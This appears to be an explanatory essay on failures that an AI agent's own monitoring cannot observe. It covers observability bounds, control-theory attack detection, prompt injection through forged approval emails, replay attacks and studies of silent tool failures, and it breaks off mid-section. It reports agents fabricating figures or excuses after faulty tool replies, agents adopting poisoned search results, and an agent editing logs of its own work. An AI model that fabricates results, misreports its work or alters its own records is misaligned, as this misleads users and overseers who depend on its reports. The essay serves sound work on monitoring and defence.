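# Failures That an AI System's Own Monitoring Cannot Observe

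## What a system's own monitoring can see

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools. Tools are programs that read or change something outside the model, such as a search service, a file or a database. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and place orders, often with nobody watching each step. They therefore depend on monitoring, and much of it is self-monitoring, which means any check that uses only what the system itself receives, computes or records. Self-monitoring catches many errors, but some failures leave this information exactly as it would be if nothing were wrong, and no improvement to the check can catch them.

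A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and returns the results. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, names four things that every harness supplies: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; an interface to tools; management of the text that the model receives; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Anthropic describes its coding product Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, define runtime checks as code that inspects observations or records and flags possible problems, and a monitor as any mechanism that turns those flags into an alarm.

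### A purchasing agent

For example, a workshop that repairs delivery vans might use an agent to buy its parts. The agent has three tools. The first queries a supplier's stock service for the price and the number of units in stock. The second reads the purchasing inbox, where mechanics send requests and the supplier sends notices. The third writes orders to the workshop's database, from which the supplier collects them every evening. The harness logs each tool call, and at the end of the day the agent writes a short report for the manager.

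Facts reach a monitor through observation channels, which here are the stock replies, the inbox, the database tool's replies and the log. The end state is the condition of the database after the agent has finished, read directly and not from the agent's report. The information in these channels can differ from the end state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for an agent's claim of completion that does not match the state of its environment.

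### One tool call from request to log entry

On Tuesday a mechanic asks for 40 oil filters, part F-20, from the supplier's northern warehouse. Before ordering, the agent checks the stock.

1. The harness gives the model a list of tools, with a name, a description and an input format for each. The workshop's programmers write the entry for the database. The supplier writes the entry for the stock service and can change it later. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside services, requires the software on the agent's side to distrust a server's notes on how its tools behave, unless it trusts the server.

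2. The model writes a request, a piece of structured text with the tool's name and the arguments "F-20" and "north". It runs nothing itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains; the harness extracts the arguments and makes the call. A bug in the harness could drop the word "north" on the way, and the model's own text would still show it.

3. The supplier's server runs the query and writes the reply: 120 units. The model never receives the program that produced this figure. Under the Model Context Protocol the server also sets the flag that marks a result as an error, so a server with an undetected fault returns a clean result. The supplier could alter the reply, and so could an intruder on its server or a compromised relay along the way.

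4. The harness copies the reply into the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* places such results in messages that the application writes, not the model. The harness can also shorten what it passes on. When a conversation in Claude Code grows too long, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the software replaces it with a summary, and early details may disappear.

5. The harness writes a log entry, and its settings determine the contents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for such records, recommends recording the tool's name and the call's identifier but leaves out the arguments and the result unless the operator asks for them. With those defaults the workshop's log would show a stock query without an error, and no figure. Anyone who can write to the log file can change it. Claude Code keeps its session records as unencrypted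 text, and Anthropic's *claude directory* names the operating system's file permissions as their only protection. Since Claude Code can run commands on the same machine, an agent with sufficient permissions could edit the record of its own work.

The workshop keeps more careful records than this. Its harness logs arguments and replies in full, and none of the agent's tools can reach the log file. Even so, the only information these records contain about the supplier's shelf is the figure in step 3.

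### The usual forms of self-monitoring

The most familiar form of monitoring is a model checking its own work. Claude Code's working cycle includes a step that verifies results, for instance by running a program's tests after an edit. The purchasing agent could compare its order with the mechanic's email or read the new row back from the database. The model's evidence is the conversation so far and any further tool results it requests. A confidence score adds no evidence because it derives from the same conversation, whether the model states it as a number or the harness computes it from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words.

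Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check that text for signs of trouble. But the agent writes the text itself, so it may be misleading if the agent has something to hide. Researchers therefore also study activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text, because an agent does not compose these the way it composes a report. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes a readout, essentially a weighted sum of activations, that estimates whether an agent is about to act without authorisation. But the network computes its activations from its input, so a fact that never entered the input cannot affect them. If a shelf is empty but the reply to a stock query gives 120 units, the activations are those of a model that has read "120 units", and the readout cannot reveal that the shelf is empty.

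The harness can run simpler checks in code, such as whether a reply has the right fields, whether a price is above zero and whether an order fits the budget. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients check structured results against the server's published format. Even the strictest of these checks cover only requests, replies and stored records.

A monitor can also read the log after the run. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, separates three viewpoints. The agent chooses its actions based on the text it has produced and received so far. A gate, a program that can block an action before it runs, has that text and the proposed action. An assessor has the most information because the completed log can include later evidence of a mistake, such as an email that arrives the next day. Huang also distinguishes the recorded state of the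 world from its true state. An ordinary log contains only the recorded state.

Whether a check counts as self-monitoring depends on the source of its evidence, not on who performs it. When a manager reads a printout of the log, the check is still self-monitoring because the harness supplies every line. An external check uses evidence that the system neither supplies nor can alter, such as a storekeeper's count of the filters on delivery. Adding more internal checks may not help. The agent's review of its order, its confidence score and the monitor of its reasoning all take the figure of 120 from the same reply, so if that reply is wrong, all three fail. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single fault that defeats two or more checks at once.

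### Unobservable, unexamined and missed failures

Suppose a large customer collected the last F-20 filters on Monday evening and nobody updated the supplier's records. On Tuesday, the supplier's reply still lists 120 units. The agent orders 40, and none arrive. Every request, reply, line of reasoning and log entry from that Tuesday is the same as it would have been with 120 filters on the shelf. The failure is unobservable by construction because the monitor has the same evidence as it would if nothing were wrong. Huang proves that no checker using only this evidence can be right in both cases, so a more capable monitor would do no better.

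Now suppose the stock records are accurate, and the reply includes one more field, a pack size of 10. The agent orders 40, and the workshop receives 40 packs, or 400 filters. The pack size is in the log, but no check compares it with the order. This is an unexamined failure, which leaves a trace in the available evidence that no check covers.

In a third version, the supplier sells filters singly, and the agent misreads the email and orders 400 instead of 40. The harness has a check that raises an alarm for orders above 500 units. The check correctly registers 400 units, so the order passes. This is a missed failure, meaning that a check for this kind of error ran but raised no alarm.

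A lower limit would catch the misread email, and a rule that multiplies the order by the pack size would catch the surplus packs. But to catch the outdated stock record, the workshop needs information from another source, for example by calling someone who can check the shelf.

Whether a monitor can observe a failure depends on the evidence it has. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) discusses services that ignore part of a request and still return a success code with a plausible answer. The workshop's supplier might ignore the word "north" and return the total stock for all its warehouses. Nothing in the reply marks the fault, so a monitor that reads only that reply cannot find it. A harness that also requests the stock of all the other warehouses and the overall total can find it, because the figures for "north"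 and the other warehouses do not add up to the total. Extra queries would not expose the outdated record, since every answer would come from the same wrong data.

All of these failures are silent, meaning they produce no error message and look like success. An operator therefore cannot tell from silence alone whether to write a new rule or look for new evidence. Silence is also a weak sign that the system is healthy. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that a monitor distinguish between conditions it has established, conditions it has found violated and conditions that remain unknown. According to the paper, treating the absence of detected violations as proof is unsound unless someone has shown that the monitor is complete for the purpose.

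The workshop is exposed to several classes of failure:

- Tool results that look correct and are wrong: the stock service returns the total for all warehouses instead of the northern one.
- False claims, altered measurements and misdescribed surroundings: a forged email announces a price cut, or the agent's instructions describe the live database as a test copy.
- Side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not ask for: the agent shrinks a colleague's open order to stay within budget.
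- Actions that no log recorded: the harness repeats a write after a timeout, and the database holds two orders where the log has one.
- Faults in the hardware, the software that runs the model, or the monitor: the monitoring program crashed on Monday, and its silence passes for a clean day.
- Evidence that the checks do not use: the pack size sits in the reply, and no rule reads it.

A coverage map sets such failures against the observation channels in a table and marks which channel could reveal each one.

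### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Two rates measure a check's performance: the miss rate, which is the share of failures it does not flag, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases it flags. Suppose the agent places 1,000 orders, of which 20 fail and 980 are sound. A check flags 15 of the failures and 49 of the sound orders, so its miss rate is 25% (5 of 20) and its false alarm rate is 5% (49 of 980). Even at that false alarm rate, 49 of the 64 alarms are false because sound orders are so much more common than failed ones. A stricter version of the check might catch 18 of the failures but flag 196 sound orders, for a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 20%.

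Calculating a miss rate requires knowing which orders actually failed. If the workshop counted only the failures its own check reported, the miss rate would be zero no matter how many the check missed.

When failures and successes produce the same evidence, a check can miss fewer failures only by raising more false alarms. Suppose ten orders have identical evidence, including a reply of 120 units, but the filters are on the shelf for only five of them. A check that raises an alarm on this evidence does so all ten times, so its miss rate is 0% and its false alarm rate is 100%. A check that stays silent has the opposite rates. One that raises an alarm at random 30% of the time will, on average, miss 70% of the failures and raise false alarms on 30% of the sound orders. The two rates add up to 100% in each case. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) states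 the general rule that when two cases produce the same observations, the two error rates of any check add up to at least 100%, however many observations it collects.

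## Why some failures cannot be seen from the inside

The trade-off between misses and false alarms also occurs outside AI, and a single gauge can illustrate its source. Suppose a gauge on a water tank reads 5 metres. The water may be at 5 metres, or it may be at 3 metres with the gauge reading 2 metres too high. Both cases give the same reading because a reading is the sum of the true level and the gauge's bias, meaning its constant error. As long as the level and the bias stay the same, taking more readings does not help, because averaging removes random noise but not the bias.

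A second gauge without bias distinguishes the two cases, because it reads 5 in one and 3 in the other. *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (2015), which deals with sensors that drift through ageing or poor calibration, calls this hardware redundancy. It also describes analytical redundancy, where a model of the system replaces the second sensor. Suppose an engineer knows that the tank's level halves every hour. After an hour, the gauge reads 2.5 metres if the level started at 5, and 3.5 metres if it started at 3. This only works if the engineer is right about the tank, because an accurate gauge could also read 3.5 if the tank drained more slowly than expected.

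*Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (2026) gives a general form of the problem for data assimilation, the practice of correcting a forecasting model with measurements. Let the vector x hold all the quantities of interest, and let the matrix H turn them into readings, Hx. If some shift z has Hz = 0, then x and x + z produce the same readings. For the tank, x is the pair (level, bias), H adds the two, and z is (−2, +2). The paper shows that a forecasting model with a suitable constant error reproduces the true states shifted by z, so the observations cannot expose that error. Statistical estimation has the same limit. All errors that differ in this way are equally likely given the observations, except for the contribution of the initial assumptions, which does not grow as the record gets longer. This argument applies to linear models. In a nonlinear model, the error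 needed to hide the shift generally changes with the state, so the observations may reveal a constant error.

### The argument in steps

An agent's monitor is in the same position as someone with one gauge.

1. Take two worlds that differ in one fact, such as whether the 40 oil filters are on the supplier's shelf. The agent's planned order is sound in one world and a failure in the other.
2. Collect everything the monitor can use up to the moment of decision: the instructions, the tool replies, the log, the model's written reasoning and its activations. Suppose all of this is the same in both worlds.
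3. A monitor is a procedure that turns this evidence into an alarm or into silence. It may be a simple rule, a second model or a vote among fifty models, and it may involve chance. Given the same evidence, it raises an alarm with the same probability.
4. The alarm is therefore as frequent when something is wrong as when nothing is, and it carries no information about which world is the real one.

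A system cannot detect a failure from the inside if every body of evidence it could have is equally probable whether or not the failure has happened. The evidence does not have to match word for word in the two cases.

A better monitor can matter only for step 2. It may find a discrepancy that everyone else overlooked, which would show that the evidence with and without the failure was never the same. People can therefore easily be wrong when they call a failure unobservable.

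The argument still holds when background knowledge is available. The workshop may know from experience that one stock figure in 200 is wrong, which may justify ordering early or keeping spares. But the suspicion applies equally to every order with the same evidence, so it does not show which one is bad.

### The observability bound

Fayyazi and colleagues built 24 task templates, on matters such as data exports, access keys and cloud costs. Each has a version where a critical action is authorised and a version where it is not. The two versions share the task, the tools and the random seed, and differ in a single fact. In one task, the agent has to cut a company's monthly cloud bill from $8,240 to below $5,000, and stopping one development cluster would save $3,400. If the agent looks up the cluster in the unauthorised version, it reads that another team has reserved the machines and that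 stopping them is not allowed. The researchers use the term "reveal" for the first step at which the agent's observations differ between the two versions.

According to the observability bound, any monitor that works from the agent's context is equally likely to raise an alarm in both worlds before the reveal. The proof is by induction. Both runs begin with the same text. If the text is the same up to some step, the model, sampling with the same seed, writes the same next action. The tool then returns the same observation, because by definition the observations do not differ before the reveal. The text therefore stays the same until the reveal. The activations follow from the text, so no monitor that reads either can distinguish the two worlds before then.

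The researchers tested this with four open-weight models and simulated tools. They scored monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen sound case. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. For violations committed before the deciding fact had appeared, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.51. Once the agents had read the fact, forecasts from their internal activations reached 0.77 to 0.95.

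If the worlds were properly matched, scores had to be near 0.5, so the experiment mainly tests the matching. The matching was worth testing because the researchers found early on that they could decode the plain random seeds from the activations. They then scrambled the seeds and balanced them across the worlds. If the seeds had differed between authorised and unauthorised runs, a monitor could have beaten chance without access to the fact itself. Such leaks are common outside the laboratory and can be useful. For example, if the supplier's records tend to be out of date after busy Mondays, a monitor with access to the day of the week can do slightly better than chance.

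### The same limit in control engineering

Control engineers worked out much of this for physical plants. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) studied attacks on power grids and water networks in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*. An intruder may tamper with the process, the sensor readings or both. They model the plant with linear equations for its state and its output (the readings that reach the monitor). In this model, an attack is undetectable exactly when the output under attack matches what the plant would produce in some normal operating condition, possibly from a different starting state. One attack they construct steals water from a reservoir without leaving a trace in the readings.

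Their results also show that what a monitor can detect depends heavily on how it uses its readings. A static monitor checks each moment separately, and it misses every attack that changes only the physical process, because the readings at any one moment are still consistent with each other. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the plant changes over time. If a tank's level should halve every hour, a dynamic monitor can flag a reading of 5 metres followed an hour later by 3.5, while a static monitor would accept both.

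Extra sensors make concealment harder. If three gauges measure one level, an attacker must shift all three readings by the same amount to evade a static monitor. To evade a dynamic monitor, the attacker must also keep the false signal consistent with the plant's equations at every instant. The attacker in this analysis knows those equations and the plant's full state at all times, which is an extreme assumption. An ordinary fault requires no such knowledge to produce a normal-looking output by accident, as happened when the collection of the last filters went unrecorded.

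Supervisory control, a related theory, covers systems that move in discrete steps, as agents do. A supervisor watches a machine's events and forbids some of the possible next ones, but it cannot see every event. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call two histories "lookalike" if they have the same visible events. Under the standard definition, a specification is observable if, for any two lookalike histories within it, it never permits a next step after one and forbids that step after the other. A supervisor that enforces the specification exists if and only if the specification is observable and also controllable, which means that events the supervisor cannot forbid never break it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* traces the observability condition to two papers from 1988 and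 presents part of its result as a statistical version of that condition.

Under this definition, an unobservable failure can occur only when two histories that the system cannot tell apart require different actions. If the northern warehouse holds either 100 or 120 filters and the workshop needs 40, the order is right in both cases, so being unable to tell them apart does no harm.

Two histories that look alike at first may also separate later. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, sets out small systems in which the error itself is invisible and the observer receives only a stream of symbols. As long as nothing goes wrong, the symbol p appears at every step. Bollig compares four ways in which an error can affect the stream:

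- The stream changes to r two steps after the error, so the observer learns of it after a fixed delay.
- The stream always changes to r eventually, but there is no limit on how long this takes.
- The p that should accompany the step with the error is missing, and an observer who counts steps notices the gap at once.
- The stream continues with p for ever, and waiting never helps.

Bollig counts only the system with the endless p as undiagnosable. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) uses a stricter test. A system fails it if, for every delay, however long, some run with a fault at least that old leaves the same trace as some fault-free run. The system with an unlimited wait for r also fails this test, because the observer can never know that it has waited long enough.

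An agent needs evidence of a failure before the damage is done. It learns that the supplier's shelf is empty only when no filters arrive. That is soon enough if the workshop can still cancel the order and buy elsewhere, but too late if a customer needed the van that morning. A check made before ordering can use only the evidence available at that point.

### Evidence that differs a little

In practice the two worlds often produce slightly different evidence. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* has a theorem for this case. It considers a gate that examines the evidence and then issues a set of permitted actions. There is a good world, in which a certain action is safe, and a bad world, in which the same action is unsafe. The theorem relates three quantities:

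- Risk (α) is the probability, in the bad world, that the permitted set contains an unsafe action.
- Loss of usefulness (β) is the probability, in the good world, that the gate withholds the safe action. Usefulness is 1 − β.
- Distance (δ) is the total variation distance between the two bodies of evidence. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two worlds assign to any one event in the evidence. It is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution in both worlds and 1 if the evidence always gives the answer away.

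The theorem is that α + β + δ ≥ 1. In the bad world, the gate permits the action with probability at most α, because the action is unsafe there. No event's probability differs by more than δ between the two worlds, so the probability of permitting the action is at most δ higher in the good world. The usefulness, 1 − β, is therefore at most α + δ, and rearranging gives the theorem.

With a distance of 0.1, a gate that lets through at most 1% of the bad orders (a risk of 0.01) can let through at most 11% of the good ones (a usefulness of 0.11). To let through 95% of the good orders at the same risk, the workshop would need evidence with a distance of at least 0.94.

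How close a gate's usefulness can get to the 11% limit depends on whether the evidence identifies some of the accurate replies or some of the inaccurate ones. Suppose 10% of the accurate stock replies carry a note that someone counted the shelf that morning, and the inaccurate replies never do. The gate can permit every order with such a note and 1% of the others, for a usefulness of 10.9%. Suppose instead that 10% of the inaccurate replies carry an old date, and the accurate ones never do. The distance is again 0.1, but most inaccurate replies look fine. Even after blocking every reply with an old date, the gate must block nearly everything else to keep the risk at 1%, so its usefulness is only 1.1%. Occasional proof that a reply is accurate is therefore worth more than an occasional warning when the limit on risk is strict, while the warning is worth more when the gate must let almost every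 good order through.

More observations can increase the distance. The paper shows that, for readings that depend linearly on the state and have normally distributed noise, the upper limit on the distance grows no faster than the square root of the number of observations. If the limit is 0.1 for one observation, it is at most 0.5 for 25. If every available test has a distance of zero, choosing each test based on earlier results does not help.

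### When an attacker chooses the evidence

An attacker can deliberately make a failure look like normal operation, which a fault does only by accident. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) examines prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in an agent's input to steer its actions. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the approval is real, but not if the sender made it up. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore the true ones.

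Their theorem divides what the agent observes into verified and unverified information. It concerns two worlds in which the agent observes the same thing, but the action is right in the good world and wrong in the bad one. In the bad world, an attacker could have produced the unverified evidence without contradicting anything verified. If the agent acts on that evidence with probability p, it does so in both worlds. It therefore errs with probability p in the bad world, by acting, and with probability 1 − p in the good world, by refusing. As with the workshop's check on ten identical replies, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the larger is at least one half.

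These are error rates within each world, not the share of errors across all the agent's work. If one refund email in 1,000 is a forgery, an agent that accepts them all is wrong once in 1,000 emails. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a forged refund costs the company $2,000 and refusing an honest request costs $1 of staff time. Accepting every email then costs an average of $2 per email, while refusing every email costs about $1, so refusing is cheaper even though it is nearly always the wrong answer. This calculation assumes that forgeries stay at one in 1,000, which is unlikely once attackers learn that the agent pays.

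As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out, the theorem does not establish whether such a pair of worlds exists in a given deployment. That depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm is used to judge whether the action is right. The theorem takes the norm as given. If a trusted service correctly told the agent whether the head of department had approved the refund, the agent could tell the two worlds apart, and the theorem would no longer apply to them.

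The "always" in the title therefore depends on a further argument that attackers can invent new contexts without limit, while each method of verification covers only some of them. The two researchers call this argument informal. It is plausible for an assistant that handles email on any subject, but weaker for an agent with a few narrow tasks. For example, a refund agent that pays only against a signed approval in the finance system does not have to judge claims of approval in emails. The researchers' experiments with forged claims do not establish the "always" either, because an agent can fall for a forgery that the available evidence would have exposed.

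### Ways out

These results all require two possible worlds that produce the same or nearly the same evidence but call for different actions. An operator can try to remove either condition.

The most direct remedy is to fetch evidence that the fault could not have changed. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude from their bound that a gate needs a second channel that fetches the deciding fact before the agent acts, which they call "verify-before-act". In the cloud task, the gate would look up the cluster's status before allowing any stop command. For claims in emails, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, asking the user, and checking external records. New evidence is useful only if it would differ between the two worlds. A phone call to the warehouse meets this condition if the person who answers checks the shelf, but not if they read the number off the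 supplier's database.

A monitor can also probe the system and watch the response. In a replay attack, an attacker records normal sensor readings and plays them back while tampering with the plant. A monitor can catch this by feeding in a test signal unknown to the attacker, because the recording contains no response to that signal. But Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that probing does not help against the best possible attack. In a linear system, the effects of the attack and the test signal add together, so the signal cannot reveal an attack that was already invisible, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal.

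The workshop could run its own probe by returning three unused filters and checking whether the supplier's figure rises from 120 to 123. If the figure stays at 120, the supplier's records are not being updated. If it rises to 123, the records reflect returns, but the probe would miss a single forgotten entry, so the shelf may still hold only the three returned filters.

Sometimes the agent can act without knowing which world it is in. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* defines a common admissible set, which contains the actions that are safe in every world the evidence has not excluded. For example, the workshop might order the filters with free cancellation and promise the customer no date until they arrive. If the shelf is empty, the workshop loses little more than some time. Better evidence excludes more worlds and so enlarges the set. Poor evidence can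 leave the set empty, and for that case the paper provides a fallback mode whose safety has been established separately. For a purchasing agent, this could mean placing no order and passing the request to the manager.

The last remedy is to design the system so that the bad world cannot occur. Suppose an agent's instructions describe a database as a test copy, where an error would be harmless. If the agent's credentials work only on test copies, nobody has to infer from the agent's evidence whether it is connected to the live database. The impossibility theorem then does not apply, because it requires a bad world that can occur.

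Safety then depends on the design argument being correct. The paper bounds the probability of a violation during a run by the sum of three terms: the probability that the monitor's estimate of the state is ever wrong, the probability at each step that the gate miscalculates, and the probability that the design argument fails. If the estimate fails in 1% of runs, the gate's calculation is exact, and the design argument has a 0.5% chance of failing, the probability of a violation is at most 1.5%. The bound holds for any agent that cannot bypass the gate, including one that makes repeated attempts. People have to estimate the 0.5% by examining the credentials and the network. If they miss that the credentials also open the live database, the agent may receive exactly the replies that a test copy would have sent.

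## Tool results that look correct and are wrong

An agent gets most of its facts from tool replies. When a tool fails silently, the reply usually carries HTTP 200, the standard code for a successful request, but the content is wrong or incomplete, or answers a different question.

### How a failed request comes back as a success

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees on a commercial people-search service. The service expects the job title as "vp" and the range with a comma, as "51,200". With both in that form, it returned 28,417 people. With the title as "vice_president", it returned none. With the range as "51-200", it returned 160,884, exactly as many as when the researchers left the range out, so the service had dropped that filter. All four replies had status code 200 and no error.

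The figure of 160,884 is the correct answer to a different question from the one asked, and the researchers found the fault only by comparing two replies. The zero is also ambiguous, because a service with no matching people would return the same result.

A service can also cut a list short. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) describes a search tool for EMDB, an archive of molecular structures, that returns at most 1,000 of the archive's more than 61,000 records. When a reply includes the total number of matches, a simple rule can detect missing records by comparing that total with the number returned, and a system without that rule has an unexamined failure. Without the total, a shortened list looks the same as a complete list of 1,000.

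Stale data often comes from a cache, which stores earlier replies to avoid repeating the same query. A cached reply may have been correct when the service produced it, but without a date it looks the same as a fresh one. Caches can also preserve errors. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a production incident in which an agent mistook a cached error page for real content and wrote a confident analysis based on it. In that system, people reading the output were the first to notice 70% of the silent failures.

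A common cause of dropped filters is a rule that appears in a service's documentation for human readers but not in its schema, the machine-readable description of its parameters. Software can check a request against the schema, but it cannot enforce a rule that appears only in the documentation. Li and colleagues sent deliberately malformed calls to services from 27 vendors. All 111 calls that broke a rule in the schema produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule found only in the documentation failed silently. Monid, an intermediary that checks calls before it forwards them, produced all but one of the 111 errors, so the experiment shows what a schema check can catch but little about how careful the vendors are. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company that runs Monid.

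Most parameters have no such protection. Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public API descriptions (an API is the interface through which programs call a service) and found a machine-checkable rule for only 15.2% of the parameters.

### How common silent failures are

Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research services. They sent each one a query without a filter, the same query with the documented filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten services ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count. The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, which returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, or 691 times the correct count. The smallest came from iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, which returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. The smaller error is harder to notice because the number is still plausible.

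The researchers tried two other mistakes. When they requested more records per page than a service allows, 6 of 14 services sent fewer without an error. Three services dropped a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a malformed date. In total, 11 of the 15 services had at least one kind of silent failure.

These figures count services that can fail when a request contains a mistake, not the share of ordinary calls that go wrong. On nine of the services, agents with correct documentation and no special protection answered 92.1% of the researchers' counting questions correctly.

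Singh and colleagues audited ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases, to find the layer in which information disappears. A request passes from the agent to a wrapper (a small program that turns it into an API call), then to the API and the database. In 198 test cases on 15 databases, the researchers confirmed 91 failures. They traced 52 to the API, 25 to the wrapper, and 11 to either the database itself or the agent's reading of the result. They could not determine the origin of the other three.

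Missing data or fields were the most frequent problem:

- AMPSphere is a database of peptides that may kill microbes. Its website gives the probability that each peptide does so and the probability that it destroys red blood cells. The API omits both.
- The API of BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, returns measures of genome quality, but the wrapper discards them.
- ChIP-Atlas gives the significance of a result as −10 × log₁₀(q), where a smaller q means stronger evidence. A score of 500 therefore means q = 10⁻⁵⁰. The agent received the 500 and read it as a raw count.

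In the first two cases, an agent that reads only the wrapper's output cannot tell that fields are missing. In the third, the score reached the agent intact, and a check against the database's documentation could have caught the error.

The share of 91 in 198 is not a failure rate for scientific tools. The researchers generated the test cases by searching for discrepancies between websites, documentation, APIs and wrappers, and they warn that the proportions depend on that search. Their definition also includes functions that a website offers but an API lacks.

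### What agents do with wrong results

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put faults into the tools of simulated environments, such as a file system, a travel agency and a trading platform. Six models from three families worked on 24 tasks over 1,920 trials. Three of the four faults, a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, produced an explicit error. The fourth let the call succeed but altered the result, for example by moving a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally.

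Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with explicit errors and 58.8% of trials with silent corruption, so they missed 41.2% of the silent cases. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. If corrupted replies were indistinguishable from sound ones, agents would have reported problems about as often for both, so many of the corrupted replies probably contained a clue. Kraishan mentions one such clue, a fuel level above the capacity of the tank. The measure relies on what agents wrote after the call, so an agent that noticed an anomaly without mentioning it counts as a miss.

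Corruption also left few traces in the end state. After a corrupted reply, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model, compared with 63.3% when two fault-free runs were matched against each other. Kraishan points out that a wrong value that an agent only reads changes the agent's report but not the environment, so someone who inspected only the files and accounts afterwards could miss the error.

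Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often such errors reach the final answer. They gave agents real files, databases and a local web server, and graded 2,100 runs with faults against known answers. They call an answer fabricated if the agent asserts a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The fabrication rate was 17.3% overall. By model, it was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 18.7% for Llama-3.1-70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

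The kind of fault affected the fabrication rate more than the model did. Results that were incomplete but looked valid led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied permission to read a file, the rate was 15.3%, and in 78.1% of those runs the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable. A further experiment used the same task and tool and changed only the content of the faulty reply. Partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, an empty result in 19.8% and an explicit denial in 16.0%.

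"Fabrication" can occur without the agent inventing anything. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows, and the agent correctly added them up to get $32,000. The true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds on it. In 91% of runs where tools returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once.

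Trying again does not always help. In experiments by Li and colleagues, 94 runs ended with an empty result because the agent had used a term the service did not recognise. The agent tried other terms in 11 of these runs, but none worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. One model answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, although the tool had returned nothing.

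### When a prompt helps

Telling agents to be careful had limited effect in two studies. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking for a brief check after every tool call. It had no measurable effect on detection of silent corruption, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%, though the test covered only two models from one family. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. Overall fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, but when tool results were incomplete, it went from 38% to 40%.

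*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with tool replies that could not answer the question. When the reply reported an error, the model never misled the user. When the reply had the status "ok" but a placeholder instead of the value, the model gave a false answer or a false excuse in up to 45.3% of cases. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a separate line before answering reduced misleading answers across all the faults from 14.10% to 0.87%.

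Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered web search results to support a plausible wrong answer. The 14 models they tested adopted it 68.0% of the time on average, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. Instructions to verify tool results reduced such errors.

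The results are consistent if a prompt can only make an agent use clues it already has. Most of the replies in Sethi and colleagues' tests were visibly unusable, and many of the models in Yang and colleagues' tests knew the right answer or could search again. An agent that receives half the rows of a table, with no sign that the rest exist, has nothing to check them against.

Software that reads only the replies has the same difficulty. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that compares an agent's final answer with the tool outputs and asks for a correction if the answer's figures are missing from those outputs or do not add up. It cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the tool results were incomplete. If a tool returns half the rows and the agent adds them correctly, the total agrees with everything the monitor can read.

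Panthi and Abdelfattah derive their checks from records of fault-free runs. Their software learns, for example, that a price is always positive or that an order's status always comes from a short list. It caught 79.6% of the silent faults in one set of tool results and raised false alarms on 1.39% of the correct ones. But when Dip and colleagues applied the method to wrong counts, it flagged 3.5% of the runs with a fault and 6.2% of those without. It missed most of these faults because a wrong count, such as 150 instead of 90, still fits the learned rules.

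### SilentGuard and the count identity

Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard to obtain the missing evidence. This addition to the harness tests a reply by sending further queries to the same service. Its main check for counts relies on the fact that, for any given condition in a query, each record that meets all the other conditions either meets that one or does not.

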